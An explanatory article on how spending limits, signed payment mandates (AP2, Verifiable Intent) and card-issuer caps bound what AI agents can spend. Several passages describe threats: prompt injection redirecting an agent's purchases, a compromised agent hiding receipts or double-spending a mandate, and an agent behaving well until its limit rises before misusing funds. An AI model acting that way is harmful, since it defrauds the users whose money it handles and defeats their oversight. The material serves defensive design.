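# Spending limits, mandates and transaction caps for AI agents that pay

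## What is a spending limit on an AI agent, and what does it bound?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions for someone else, in this case purchases and payments. The user is the person or firm whose money the agent spends. A spending limit is a rule that another party, such as a bank or a wallet company, applies to the agent's payments, so that any payment that breaks the rule fails.

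Suppose a design studio tells an agent to buy two toner cartridges for less than $150. The simplest way to let the agent pay is to give it the studio's ordinary credit card number. But the agent could then also buy twelve cartridges, a printer or a flight, up to the card's credit limit, because the $150 limit exists only in the conversation between the studio and the agent. If the agent misreads the instruction, or a fraudulent web page supplies a different one, the bank that receives the charge cannot tell.

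Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 to address a gap in existing payment systems, which assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent pays, these systems cannot show that the user authorized the purchase or that the request matches what the user wanted, and it is unsettled who is accountable for a mistake. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, points out that most payment regimes require a payment to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognized representative, whereas an agent's individual payments may match no explicit instruction. The user has authorized a range of possible payments, and a spending limit specifies the part of that range that a machine can check.

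### How a payment goes through

The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* describes a typical card payment. At checkout, the merchant's system sends the amount and card details to the processor, which handles card payments for the merchant. The processor passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank or company that provided the card. The issuer checks whether the cardholder's account has enough funds or credit, approves or declines the payment, and sends the answer back the same way. The money moves later, when the merchant's system submits the day's approved payments in a batch and the processor requests the funds.

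The issuer decides before any money moves, so its decision is a natural place to enforce a limit. But the issuer ordinarily checks the funds, not whether the studio wanted toner or a flight.

Customers can also dispute a card payment after making it. Stanford University's guidance for its own merchants defines a chargeback as a reversal that the cardholder's bank or card issuer initiates when the customer disputes a charge, whereas a refund comes from the merchant. If the customer wins the dispute, the merchant may lose the sale amount and owe fees. What a customer can dispute depends on the card. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* explains that US federal law lets credit card holders contest charges for goods that never arrived, while the debit card rules mostly cover errors in the transfer itself.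 Agents further complicate disputes. Visa, in *Agentic payments from the ground up*, acknowledges that the industry designed its chargeback time limits and evidence rules for commerce at human speed, where there is usually one clear order to refer to.

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. *Payment Stablecoins and Cross Border Payments* (Kim, Ruprecht and Styczynski, 2026) explains that once the sender holds the tokens, they can pass directly to a receiver who has access to the same platform, with no intermediary. No card issuer can decline the payment, and there is no chargeback. Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, warns in its *Legal & Privacy* terms that transfers are irreversible and that it cannot recall them. It reserves the right to block addresses, but a block only stops tokens from moving on and does not send them back. If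 an agent pays in stablecoins, the limit therefore has to be enforced by the wallet (the software that controls the tokens) or by some other check before the transfer. If the limit fails, the user has little other protection.

### The kinds of limit

Six kinds of limit recur across cards and wallets:

- A transaction cap is the most an agent may spend in a single payment.
- A budget is the most it may spend in total, over a task, a period or the life of a mandate (a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay).
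- A limit on the number of payments does what its name suggests. The strictest version is a single-use card: Emburse, in *Spending Restrictions*, describes one that suspends automatically after its first use.
- A list of allowed payees or merchant categories restricts where the money can go. With Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a business can allow or block categories such as bakeries, and whole countries.
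- An expiry ends the agent's authority at a set time.
- An approval threshold is the amount or condition above which a human must confirm a payment.

Most products combine several of these. According to VentureBeat, users of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's program for purchases by agents, can set spending limits and merchant categories and require real-time approval for certain transactions. A Visa executive gave the example of a $500 ceiling on a hotel or an airline ticket. Mastercard gives the agent a substitute for the card number, called an agent token, and promises in *Agentic commerce momentum* that the agent acts within permissions and limits that the user defines. For programmable stablecoin wallets, Davidovic and Tourpe list a similar set, including velocity controls, which limit how quickly one payment can follow another.

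These limits bound different things, and some don't bound total spending. With only a $100 transaction cap, an agent making one thousand payments an hour could spend $100,000 an hour, and Visa writes of agents that transact thousands of times an hour. Similarly, an approval threshold of $50 with no budget allows any number of $49 payments without a human seeing them. A merchant list restricts whom the agent can pay but not how much.

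Setting a limit on one category can loosen the limit on others. Each of Stripe's spending limits applies only to its own categories, so a limit of $40 a week on fast food doesn't restrict car rental. Stripe also gives a new card a default limit of $500 a day, but only if the business has set no limit of its own. Read literally, this means a business that sets only the fast-food limit loses the $500 default, and its other purchases are limited only by Stripe's separate ceiling of $10,000 per authorization.

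Limits also differ in how they change. A fixed limit stays the same until it is spent, like the one-time budget Ramp describes in *Can spend program limits reset on a daily, weekly, or monthly cycle?* Other limits change when a person decides to change them. VentureBeat reports that Visa lets consumers begin with small, low-risk transactions before they grant an agent greater purchasing authority. A third kind changes by rule, without a new human decision each time. A rising limit, for example, starts low and increases as the agent builds a record of good conduct. A daily reset is not a change in this sense, because it restores the same $500 however the agent has behaved.

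### Exposure

What a user needs to know is how much money could go before somebody stops the agent. That figure is the exposure: the most that can be lost before the agent's authority ends. It is the smaller of two amounts, the funds the agent can reach and the total that the caps permit in the time available. In symbols:

exposure = min(F, P), with P = min(c × n, B × k)

F is the funds available, c is the transaction cap, and n is the number of payments the agent can make before its authority ends. B is the budget per period, and k is the number of budget periods the agent can draw on in that time. Without a budget, the B × k term drops out, and a fast agent can make so many payments that the exposure is in practice everything in the account.

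Suppose an agent has a transaction cap of $100 and a budget of $500 a day, and its user withdraws its authority after three days. The limits allow it to spend 3 × $500 = $1,500, but if the account holds only $900, the exposure is $900. The transaction cap doesn't affect the $1,500 limit here, which would be the same with a cap of $50 or $250. However, a lower cap forces the agent to spread the same loss over more payments, which gives the user more chances to notice.

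The three days are the least certain part of the calculation unless an expiry date fixes them in advance. Without one, k depends on how soon a person spots the problem and how quickly the stop takes effect. If that takes two weeks, the same caps permit $7,000. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that revocation must spread quickly across agents, wallets and payment providers. In this example, each day of delay allows up to another $500 in spending.

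The possible total grows with the number of agents as well as the number of days. Twenty agents with these caps can spend 20 × $1,500 = $30,000 in the same three days without any of them exceeding its limit. A shared cap can reduce that total. Stripe applies a cardholder's limit across all of that cardholder's cards, so if the twenty agents use twenty cards under one cardholder with a limit of $2,000 a day, the most they can spend in three days falls to $6,000. This depends on how the firm sets up its accounts, because twenty agents registered as twenty cardholders would have no shared limit, except perhaps the balance they draw on.

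In real systems, spending can exceed these figures. Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds, and a fast agent can make several payments in that time. Tips and fees added after approval can also push a card over its limit. The figures also cover only money paid. Thoughtworks points out that ten individually permitted purchases may leave a firm dependent on one supplier or bound by overlapping contracts.

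### Calendar days and rolling windows

A budget of $500 a day can be a calendar budget, in which the amount counted as spent returns to zero at a fixed hour. Stripe starts every date-based interval at midnight UTC, and so does Ramp for its daily limits, while Emburse resets US accounts at midnight Pacific time. An agent can then spend $500 at 23:58 and another $500 at 00:02, which is $1,000 in four minutes, without exceeding its limit on either day. Longer periods allow more to be spent around the reset. A budget of $3,000 a month permits $6,000 within minutes at the turn of the month.

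A daily limit may also reset during the user's day. Midnight UTC is 4 p.m. in California in winter and 5 p.m. in summer, so an agent working for a firm there could spend two daily budgets in one afternoon.

A rolling window works differently. Before each payment the system adds up everything the agent spent in the preceding 24 hours and declines the payment if the new total would pass $500. Each earlier payment drops out of the count 24 hours after it took place. An agent that has spent its $500 by 23:58 on Monday gets nothing more until late on Tuesday, and midnight makes no difference. Some virtual-card services count this way. (A virtual card is a card number that exists only electronically, with its own limits and expiry.)

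Both methods allow the same average of $500 a day over a long period, but their worst cases differ. Suppose the user in the example above grants authority at noon on Monday and withdraws it at noon on Thursday. Those 72 hours touch four calendar days, so a calendar budget permits $2,000, while a rolling window permits $1,500. For the twenty agents, the limits are $40,000 and $30,000. In general, an interval of k whole days can touch k + 1 calendar days, so a calendar budget can permit one extra day's spending. This matters most when the user means to stop the agent quickly.

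### The main launches, 2024 to 2026

Most of the systems that apply these limits to agents are less than two years old. The dates for the spring 2025 launches come from two Agentic Payment Research documents: *Executive Summary*, which is a secondary timeline, and *Future Directions*. The later 2025 dates, except AP2's, come from The Paypers' *The road to agentic commerce*. The dates for the Universal Commerce Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Suite come from Davidovic and Tourpe, and the date for the Link agent wallet comes from AI4FIs' newsletter *Stripe rewired the credit card*.

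| Date | Launch |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Stripe agent toolkit |
| April 2025 | Visa Intelligent Commerce; Mastercard Agent Pay |
| May 2025 | x402, a protocol for paying inside ordinary web requests |
| 16 September 2025 | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) |
| 29 September 2025 | Agentic Commerce Protocol and Instant Checkout (OpenAI and Stripe) |
| 14 October 2025 | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol |
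| January 2026 | Universal Commerce Protocol (Google) |
| March 2026 | Machine Payments Protocol (Stripe and Tempo) |
| 29 April 2026 | Link agent wallet (Stripe) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Mastercard Agent Suite |
| 2026 | x402 Foundation; Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines |

A launch date is poor evidence that anyone uses the product. In April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe still described the adoption of agents in payments as early and limited. Specifications also change after launch; AP2, for example, is already at version 0.2.

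Lenders commonly give a new borrower a small limit and raise it after a run of good repayments. Visa's advice to start an agent on small purchases looks similar, but the resemblance does not show that payment companies have adopted the lenders' method or that it suits agents. A borrower can defeat the method by behaving well until the limit is high and then taking the money, a strategy called build-then-defraud. If an agent did the same, the user's exposure would depend on the limit in force when the agent started misusing the money, however small the first limit was.

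## How does a signed mandate limit what an agent may buy?

The design studio's $150 limit on toner existed only in its conversation with the agent, so no bank or shop could apply it. A mandate puts the limit in a digital document that the studio signs and the agent presents when it pays. A company that receives the mandate can refuse a purchase that breaks the limit.

The signature protects the limit from tampering. To sign, the studio's device combines the exact text of the mandate with a secret number, the private key, and produces a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code belongs to that text. If the agent changed $150 to $1,500 afterwards, the check would fail. But a signature can't stop a payment by itself, so a company still has to read the mandate, compare the payment with the limit, and withhold the money if the payment is too high.

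Google's AP2 works this way. Its documentation still described version 0.2 in late August 2026. Google released that version around the time it published *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, which announced the protocol's donation to an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the association's announcement to 28 April 2026.

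The September 2025 version had three kinds of mandate, and some software still uses their names. In goodmeta's *agent verifier*, a third-party library, the user signs an intent mandate to let the agent spend on its own. The merchant signs a cart mandate to commit to a price, and the user then approves that specific purchase. The third kind, the payment mandate, remains in version 0.2. A checkout mandate roughly replaces the other two, because it can hold either general conditions or one finished cart.

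The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and it goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent pays, to whom and from which card or account. It goes to the card network, to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet. Both come in an open and a closed form:

| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
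|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Acceptable items and merchants | One cart that the merchant has signed |
| Payment | Conditions such as a cap, a budget or a list of payees | One amount, one payee, one card or account |

If the user is present when the cart is ready, they can sign the closed mandates directly. If they want to leave before then, they first sign open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones later.

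### A purchase with the user absent

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the credential provider, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the trusted surface. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. One company can fill several roles, but the trusted surface may not rely on a language model. Merchants, processors and credential providers may use agents to communicate, as long as deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, checks the mandates.

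This rule follows from AP2's assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and obeys. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. Even if planted text persuades an agent to buy something else, it can't change the result when a program compares $199 with $200.

Those are the figures in the specification's own example. A user wants one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant, for no more than $200. The purchase then goes as follows:

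1. The agent drafts the conditions. An open checkout mandate names the sneakers, the quantity and the shop. An open payment mandate sets a range of $0 to $200 and names the same shop as payee.
2. The user reads both drafts on the trusted surface and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs them with the user's key. It also links them through a hash, a short code that changes if anyone changes the text behind it, so the authority to pay covers only purchases under these checkout conditions.
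3. Both open mandates contain the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can complete them, so a thief who copies the mandates can't use them. The user now leaves.
4. The agent fills a cart with one pair at $199, and the merchant signs the cart. With this signature the merchant commits to the goods and the price.
5. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so neither works for a different cart.
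6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and compares the purchase with every payment condition. The amount is 19,900 cents and the maximum is 20,000, so it passes. The credential provider then issues a payment token, a substitute for the card details that is good for this purchase. It may pass the mandates to the card network, which has to run the same checks.
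7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the cart is the one it signed and that the items and shop meet the user's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment.
8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which record success or an error.

For a $201 purchase, the credential provider's comparison in step 6 would fail, and the provider would not issue a token. The agent never has general card details that it could use elsewhere, which is much better than giving it the studio's credit card.

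In the example, the agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the user's approval, and the open mandates expire after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The expiry matters because the documentation gives the user few other ways to end the agent's authority. AP2 suggests that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, but treats management through an outside trusted surface as out of scope. If the agent has gone wrong, its own management screen is an unreliable way to stop it, and the user might have to wait for the mandate to expire or block the card.

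The protection also depends on who signs. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a credential, and the user's device signs with it. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the user the conditions and signs with its own key. In the second case, merchants and credential providers must trust that the company asked the user and kept the key away from its agent.

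Under both arrangements, the agent drafts the conditions. If the studio asks for a $150 limit and the agent drafts $1,500, the code will enforce $1,500 unless the studio notices the wrong figure before approving it.

### Which items the agent may put in the cart

A checkout mandate can restrict which merchants the agent buys from and which items it buys. For the studio's toner, it could list the product codes of the acceptable cartridges and require a quantity of two. A cart with twelve cartridges would fail, and so would one with two cartridges and a printer, because the cart must contain the required quantities and nothing else.

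Checking a cart against a mandate is harder when one product could satisfy two requirements. Suppose a mandate requires one cartridge of type A or B, and one of type A. The cart contains one A and one B. A program that assigns the A to the first requirement has only the B left for the second, so it wrongly rejects the cart. Assigning the B to the first requirement would satisfy both. AP2 suggests using a maximum-flow algorithm, a standard method that finds a valid assignment whenever one exists.

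All of this relies on product codes, but many instructions can't be reduced to them. One of the documentation's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can check the $1,000, but none of the standard conditions expresses "close to the main stage". Developers may define new conditions if they also supply the rule for checking them. A company that doesn't recognize a condition must treat it as failed, which is the safer choice. It can then ask for the user to return and approve the finished cart. A merchant may also require this approval if it isn't sure it can satisfy a vague request.

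### The eight payment conditions

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight conditions, which it calls constraints. Five of them control where the money comes from, where it goes and when:

- *Allowed payees* lists the merchants that may receive the money.
- *Allowed payment instruments* lists the cards or accounts that the agent may use.
- *Allowed payment initiation service providers* lists the firms that may start a bank payment on the user's behalf.
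- *Reference* ties the payment mandate to one open checkout mandate, as in the sneaker example.
- *Execution date* sets the earliest and latest dates for the payment.

The other three (amount range, agent recurrence and budget) control how much the agent can spend. None of the eight raises a limit as the agent builds a record of good conduct.

An amount range is a transaction cap with an optional minimum. The payment has to fall within the range and use the same currency. In the sneaker example, this is the only limit on the amount. It is enough if the agent can use the mandate only once, because the agent can then spend at most $200.

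Agent recurrence lets the agent use one mandate repeatedly. The user chooses a frequency, from daily to annually or on demand, and may set a maximum number of payments. Before each payment, the company verifying the mandate checks whether enough time has passed since the last one. AP2 doesn't define "enough" in hours or days, so two companies could disagree about whether a monthly payment made on 31 January may repeat on 28 February. The rule for the maximum is also ambiguous. It requires the maximum to be greater than or equal to "the current occurrences", so a company that counts only earlier payments would allow a thirteenth payment under a mandate with a maximum of 12.

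A budget caps the total the agent can spend through recurring use of the mandate. Suppose the studio allows payments of up to $200, once a week, at most ten times, with a budget of $1,000. Without the budget, the agent could spend 10 × $200 = $2,000, so the budget halves the maximum. If the studio instead chose "on demand" and set neither a maximum count nor a budget, only the expiry date and the funds in the account would limit the total.

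The budget covers the whole life of the mandate and doesn't reset monthly, so a user can't directly use the eight conditions to allow "$1,000 a month, in as many payments as it takes". The user could sign a new mandate each month, or define a new condition and hope that the relevant companies support it.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example sets a minimum of 10.00 and a maximum of 100.50, which look like dollars. This error appears in both the June 2026 copy and the 25 August copy. The sneaker example correctly uses 20,000 for $200. The documentation states no unit for budgets, and its example is 1000.00.

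Confusing cents with dollars could change a limit by a factor of 100. If one developer writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another company's software reads the figure as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000. The opposite mistake reduces it to $10, which is inconvenient but safe. Until the specification defines the unit, companies that exchange mandates would need to agree on one.

### Why a budget needs a running total

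The budget rule itself is short. If B is the budget, S the total already spent and x the new payment, the payment passes when

S + x ≤ B

and after approval x becomes part of S. With a budget of $1,000 and $750 already spent, a payment of $250 passes, because the total comes to exactly $1,000. A payment of $300 would bring it to $1,050 and fails.

The agent presents an open mandate, which contains the budget B, and a closed mandate, which contains the payment x. Neither contains S, the amount already spent. The user signed the open mandate before the first payment, and changing its text would invalidate the signature. A mandate for $1,000 therefore looks the same whether the agent has spent nothing or $999. A company that has only the mandate and a request for $300 would approve the request, because 300 is less than 1,000.

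A budget requires someone to keep a record of spending, check it before every payment and update it afterwards. A transaction cap doesn't require a record, because each payment can be compared with the cap on its own.

Even a single record of the agent's spending can fail to enforce a limit if payments come quickly. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 limit has spent $750 and sends two requests for $250 at the same moment, each to a different company server. Each server reads a total of $750, calculates a new total of $1,000 and approves the payment, so the agent spends $1,250. To prevent this, the system has to check the total and set the money aside in one uninterrupted step, so that the second request is checked against a total of $1,000.

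Lost replies cause another difficulty. If the agent requests a $250 payment and hears nothing back, it may not know whether the payment went through. Trying again could pay the merchant twice. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, argues that a signed token alone can't enforce a budget across several copies of a system or handle such retries safely. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that has no standing as a standard, and its author works for a company in the field. It proposes a sequence of reserve, execute and commit:

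1. Before the payment, the system reserves $250 of the remaining budget.
2. It attempts the payment.
3. If the payment succeeds, the system commits the reservation and counts the $250 as spent.

Schrock separates a payment that never took effect from one whose outcome is unknown. The system can therefore release the $250 only in the first case, because releasing it when the outcome is unknown could let the agent spend it again. The cautious choice is to leave the money reserved until someone finds out what happened, even though this may hold up a legitimate purchase.

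### Who keeps the total

AP2 states that applying a budget requires a record of earlier spending, but doesn't assign that record to any of the five roles. The credential provider seems the natural choice, though this is an inference from the order of the steps. It issues the token the agent needs for each payment, so if one credential provider handles every payment under a mandate, it sees every amount and can keep a complete total.

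A mandate can allow more than one account, however. Suppose the studio lets its agent pay with a card from one wallet company or a bank account at another provider, under a single budget of $1,000. If each provider applies the limit correctly but counts only its own payments, the agent could spend $1,000 through each, or $2,000 altogether. This too is an inference, but version 0.2 defines no shared total that would rule it out. A merchant's payment processor is even less able to track the agent's total spending, because it ordinarily sees only payments to the merchants it serves.

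The agent sees all of its own payments, and under AP2 it is expected to save the receipts and reduce its remaining authority accordingly. But the protocol is also designed on the assumption that an attacker may control the agent. Signed receipts prove that the payments they record took place, but not that the agent has shown every receipt. An agent that has spent $750 in three payments could present the first receipt and leave out the other two.

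The same weakness affects mandates meant for one purchase. An agent under an attacker's control could sign two $199 purchases against the same $200 mandate and present both before either receipt arrives. AP2 forbids this, but it relies on the part of the shopping agent driven by a language model, which planted text can influence, to follow the rule. It suggests one possible safeguard, which is to have ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject the duplicate, but they don't have to. The documentation elsewhere describes the worst-case loss as "strictly bounded". This is true of each purchase, but the total is bounded only if the agent's software works or a company outside the agent chooses to look for duplicates.

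Several methods could give everyone the same spending total, but each has drawbacks. The mandate could carry a ledger in which each merchant signs its own entry. But every merchant could then see what the user had bought elsewhere, and a dishonest agent could present an old copy without the latest entries. An outside service that keeps the ledger avoids both problems, but every payment then depends on that service being available and correct.

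EMVCo, which manages the card industry's shared EMV specifications, has proposed an outside service of this kind. Its draft *EMV Agentic Payments Framework for Specifications* says that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a shared "state" that several companies can consult. The draft introduces Intent Services, which would let authorized companies register, retrieve and update what a consumer has permitted before, during and after a purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an agent that makes $70 purchases under a monthly limit. The first three comply, but a fourth could exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September 2026, so the service is still a proposal that a studio cannot yet use.

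MPCP's *SignedBudgetAuthorization (SBA)*, a specification for payments in digital tokens, instead makes one party, the "session authority", responsible for tracking the total. The session authority signs each payment, and may do so only if the payment fits within the remaining budget. The company that checks the payment confirms the signature and compares the amount with the overall maximum, without tracking earlier payments. If $750 of a $1,000 budget has been spent, a $300 payment would still pass this check, so the session authority has to refuse to sign it. This design makes checking simple and fast, but a session authority that has a bug or is controlled by an attacker could approve ten payments of $300 without any checker noticing.

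The hosted service in goodmeta's library also keeps the total in one place, but it combines the check with a hold on the budget. When the payment finishes, the service either confirms the payment or releases the hold. Such a service prevents two simultaneous requests from claiming the same part of the budget, as long as every payment goes through it.

### When an agent has sub-agents

An agent may divide its work among other agents. The studio's main agent, with a budget of $1,000, might have one sub-agent buy toner, another buy paper and a third buy software licences. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents, so it has no rule for sharing the $1,000 among them.

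Each open mandate names the public key of one agent, so a sub-agent with its own key can't complete it. The studio could have the main agent sign every purchase for its sub-agents under one mandate. Whoever keeps that mandate's total would then also cover the sub-agents' spending. Alternatively, the studio could sign a separate mandate for each sub-agent. Three mandates with budgets of $1,000 each would permit $3,000 of spending, unless someone kept a combined total. Both arrangements are inferences from the rules about keys, since the specification describes neither.

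The Agent Identity Protocol, a separate scheme for delegating authority through signed tokens, treats a budget as a ceiling on each token but does not limit what several tokens permit together. If the main agent gives each of its three sub-agents a token with a ceiling of $600, each ceiling is below the original $1,000, but the sub-agents can spend $1,800 in total.

To keep the total within $1,000, a system has to subtract each sub-agent's share from the main budget before the sub-agent can spend it. This extends the reserve step from single payments to whole sub-agents. If S is what the main agent has spent itself and b₁ to bₙ are the shares it has given out, the system must maintain

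S + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

With $1,000 available, the main agent could reserve $500 for a toner agent and $300 for paper. That would leave $200, so a $600 request for software would fail immediately. If the toner agent divides its $500 among further sub-agents under the same rule, their shares can't total more than $500, so the original limit holds however many levels of agents there are.

Reserving money in this way can leave it idle. If the toner agent needs only $100 of its $500 while the software agent needs $400, the software agent has to wait for the toner agent to return what it didn't use, even though the studio has the money. Ceilings per token avoid this problem because all the sub-agents can draw on the same money, but the limit is weaker. Reservations are also unsafe if the main agent records them itself, because an attacker who controls it can promise the same $500 twice. A company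 outside the agent therefore has to keep the record, or the shares have to be in separate accounts with their own limits.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

On 5 March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a closely related design that it developed with Google and aligned with AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized. Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, so the article is an announcement rather than an independent assessment. Mastercard published the specification openly and planned to build it into Agent Pay, its program for payments by agents.

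Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, arranges the signed documents in three layers:

1. The credential provider signs a credential for the user. It identifies the card and contains the public key of the user's device, and it lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs what the user wants. If the agent is to act alone, this layer contains the conditions and the agent's public key, and it lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
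3. The agent signs the specific purchase. This layer lasts about five minutes and has two parts, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the cart for the merchant. A matching code in each part shows that they concern the same purchase.

Each layer contains the public key needed to check the next one. A card network can check the credential provider's signature first, then the user's key, the agent's key, and finally the purchase. If any check fails, the network has no proof that the user authorized the agent.

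The third layer exists only in autonomous mode, where the agent chooses what to buy within the user's limits. For example, the user might ask for a tennis racket and some balls for less than $300 from a named shop. In immediate mode, the user confirms the exact cart and price, such as three tennis balls for $5.99. The agent only forwards this approval and gets no key of its own in the mandate. The approval lasts about 15 minutes.

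The modes correspond closely to AP2's purchases with the user absent and present. In autonomous mode, the second layer serves the same purpose as AP2's open mandates, and the third serves the same purpose as its closed ones. The two projects differ more in what they cover. AP2 also assigns roles and checks to the companies in a purchase, whereas Mastercard concentrates on the chain of credentials and how to verify it, and leaves dispute resolution out of scope. In both, the signed records could serve as evidence in a dispute.

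Verifiable Intent has similar limits on what a machine can enforce. According to Mastercard, software can enforce restrictions on amounts, payees and merchants, while a product's name, brand, colour and size serve as context. An agent that buys a racket in the wrong colour for $280 may therefore pass the automatic checks. As in AP2, signatures don't provide a running total. EMVCo says its Intent Services complement Verifiable Intent by handling budgets and other permissions that last over time.

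The longer lifetimes can also increase exposure, since the agent may have 30 days to spend instead of the one hour in AP2's sneaker example. But 30 days is too short for a year of monthly payments, so the user would have to renew the agent's authority.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent may eventually become one standard. A FIDO Alliance working group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, has taken contributions from Google and Mastercard as the starting point for the alliance's own specifications on purchases by agents. PYMNTS reports that the group will review both designs and develop them further, which could change the names and rules of the mandates.

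## How do card networks and card issuers enforce a cap?

A signed mandate doesn't show how much an agent has already spent, but a card issuer can track this because almost every charge needs its approval. The issuer can add up the charges it has approved and decline any new charge that would take the total over the limit, regardless of the agent's instructions.

An issuer can count only payments on its own cards, so cards from two issuers have no shared limit. A card network can apply rules too. Visa lets companies restrict business cards by spending over time, merchant category, location and business hours. According to Visa's terms, these rules work only on payments that pass through VisaNet, its processing system.

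The issuer also learns little about what the agent is buying. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide for businesses that give cards to agents, shows an approval request that includes the amount and the merchant's name, category, city and country, but no list of items. From such a request, the issuer couldn't distinguish a $140 order of toner cartridges from a $140 desk lamp bought at the same shop.

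A business can partly fill this gap by adding its own check. When it creates a Stripe card, it can attach notes such as an order number or the one merchant the agent should pay. Stripe then asks the business's software to approve or decline each charge. By default, the software has two seconds to respond before Stripe falls back on the card's ordinary rules. If the business's server is down, charges skip this stricter check, but the ordinary spending limits still apply because Stripe runs them first.

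### An $80 purchase, then one for $30

Suppose the studio gives its agent a card with a budget of $100 a month, and the agent orders a catered lunch for $80. The caterer asks the issuer to authorize the charge. Nothing has been spent yet that month, so the issuer approves it and counts $80 against the budget. That afternoon the agent tries to buy $30 of paper. The issuer declines the charge because it would bring the total to $110.

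If the $100 were a transaction cap instead, both purchases would pass.

Stripe's *Partial authorization* describes a way for merchants to accept approval for part of an amount when the available balance is too low. If the merchant supports this, the issuer could approve the remaining $20 instead of declining the full $30, and the agent would need another way to pay the last $10.

A limit set exactly at the price can block a purchase the user wants. Spendesk, which provides cards to businesses, warns that some merchants run a small test authorization in addition to the real one. On a card limited to $80, a $1 test would leave $79, and the $80 charge would fail. Spendesk suggests setting the limit slightly higher, which also lets the agent spend a few dollars more than it needs.

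### When the final charge differs

An authorization covers the amount the merchant expects to charge. The merchant sends the final amount later, in a step called capture, and it can differ from the authorized amount. By then, the issuer can no longer refuse the charge. According to Stripe, captures for approved authorizations always succeed.

If the caterer adds a $24 tip to the $80 lunch, the final charge is $104, which exceeds the agent's $100 budget even though the issuer applied the limit correctly. The overrun can be larger if the issuer approves another purchase before the tip is added. If the paper had cost $20, the issuer would have approved it, bringing the total to $100, and the tip would then have raised it to $124.

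Put generally:

total spent = amounts approved + later changes

The limit controls only the authorized amount, so it can't guarantee that an agent will never exceed it in ordinary card payments. In an example from Stripe's guide, a $75 authorization becomes a $92 charge. The guide mentions tips, suppliers that ship part of an order but charge for all of it, and merchants that process the wrong amount. The business can use software to compare the authorized and charged amounts and dispute the extra $17, but it must submit the dispute within 110 days of the charge clearing.

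Fuel is a special case because the pump needs approval before anyone knows how much the driver will take. Stripe cites US fuel stations as an example of where partial authorization is useful. If the budget has $20 left, the issuer can approve $20 rather than refuse the whole request.

In *Issuing*, a support page on faulty transactions, Stripe expects most merchants to capture a payment (send the final amount) within seven days, but gives hotels more time because guests book well before they stay. An $80 booking could therefore become a $95 charge weeks later, after the studio has checked the agent's spending and given it a new task.

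Refunds cause the opposite problem. If the caterer cancels and returns the $80, the studio might expect the agent to be able to spend that $80 again. But the issuer may not know which purchase the refund belongs to. Stripe tries to match each refund to its original authorization, but it calls this an inexact science and may find the wrong authorization or none. A system that automatically restored the budget after each refund could therefore credit the wrong agent or task.

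A merchant can also charge a card without approval, which is called a force capture. This has legitimate uses, such as selling food on an aircraft without an internet connection. HCB, a platform that manages money for clubs and nonprofits, can't block these charges and can only dispute them afterwards, according to sampoder, a developer who documents its card system. These charges sometimes push a group's balance below zero. In the example above, the paper shop could in principle force through the $30 that the issuer had declined.

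### Visa Intelligent Commerce

An ordinary card limit doesn't tell the issuer what the user asked for. Visa Intelligent Commerce adds a record of the user's instruction, which Visa can compare with the agent's request and then with the merchant's charge. Visa describes the setup for companies that provide agents, and Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) covers purchases through agents on merchants' own websites. If the studio used such an agent to buy toner for less than $150, the process would go roughly as follows:

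1. The studio enters its card details, and the agent's provider asks Visa for an agent token. The provider keeps the token instead of the card number. The issuer may ask the studio to prove that the card is its own, for example with a code sent by text message.
2. The studio creates a passkey, a login key stored on its device, which Visa links to the card. The studio does this and the first step once per card.
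3. The studio states what it wants and confirms its identity. The agent sends Visa the instruction, and Visa returns an ID number for it.
4. When the agent has found the cartridges, it asks Visa for payment credentials. It must state the total, the currency, and the merchant's name, country and web address.
5. Visa compares this request with the studio's instruction. If they match, the agent receives credentials for that merchant and amount.
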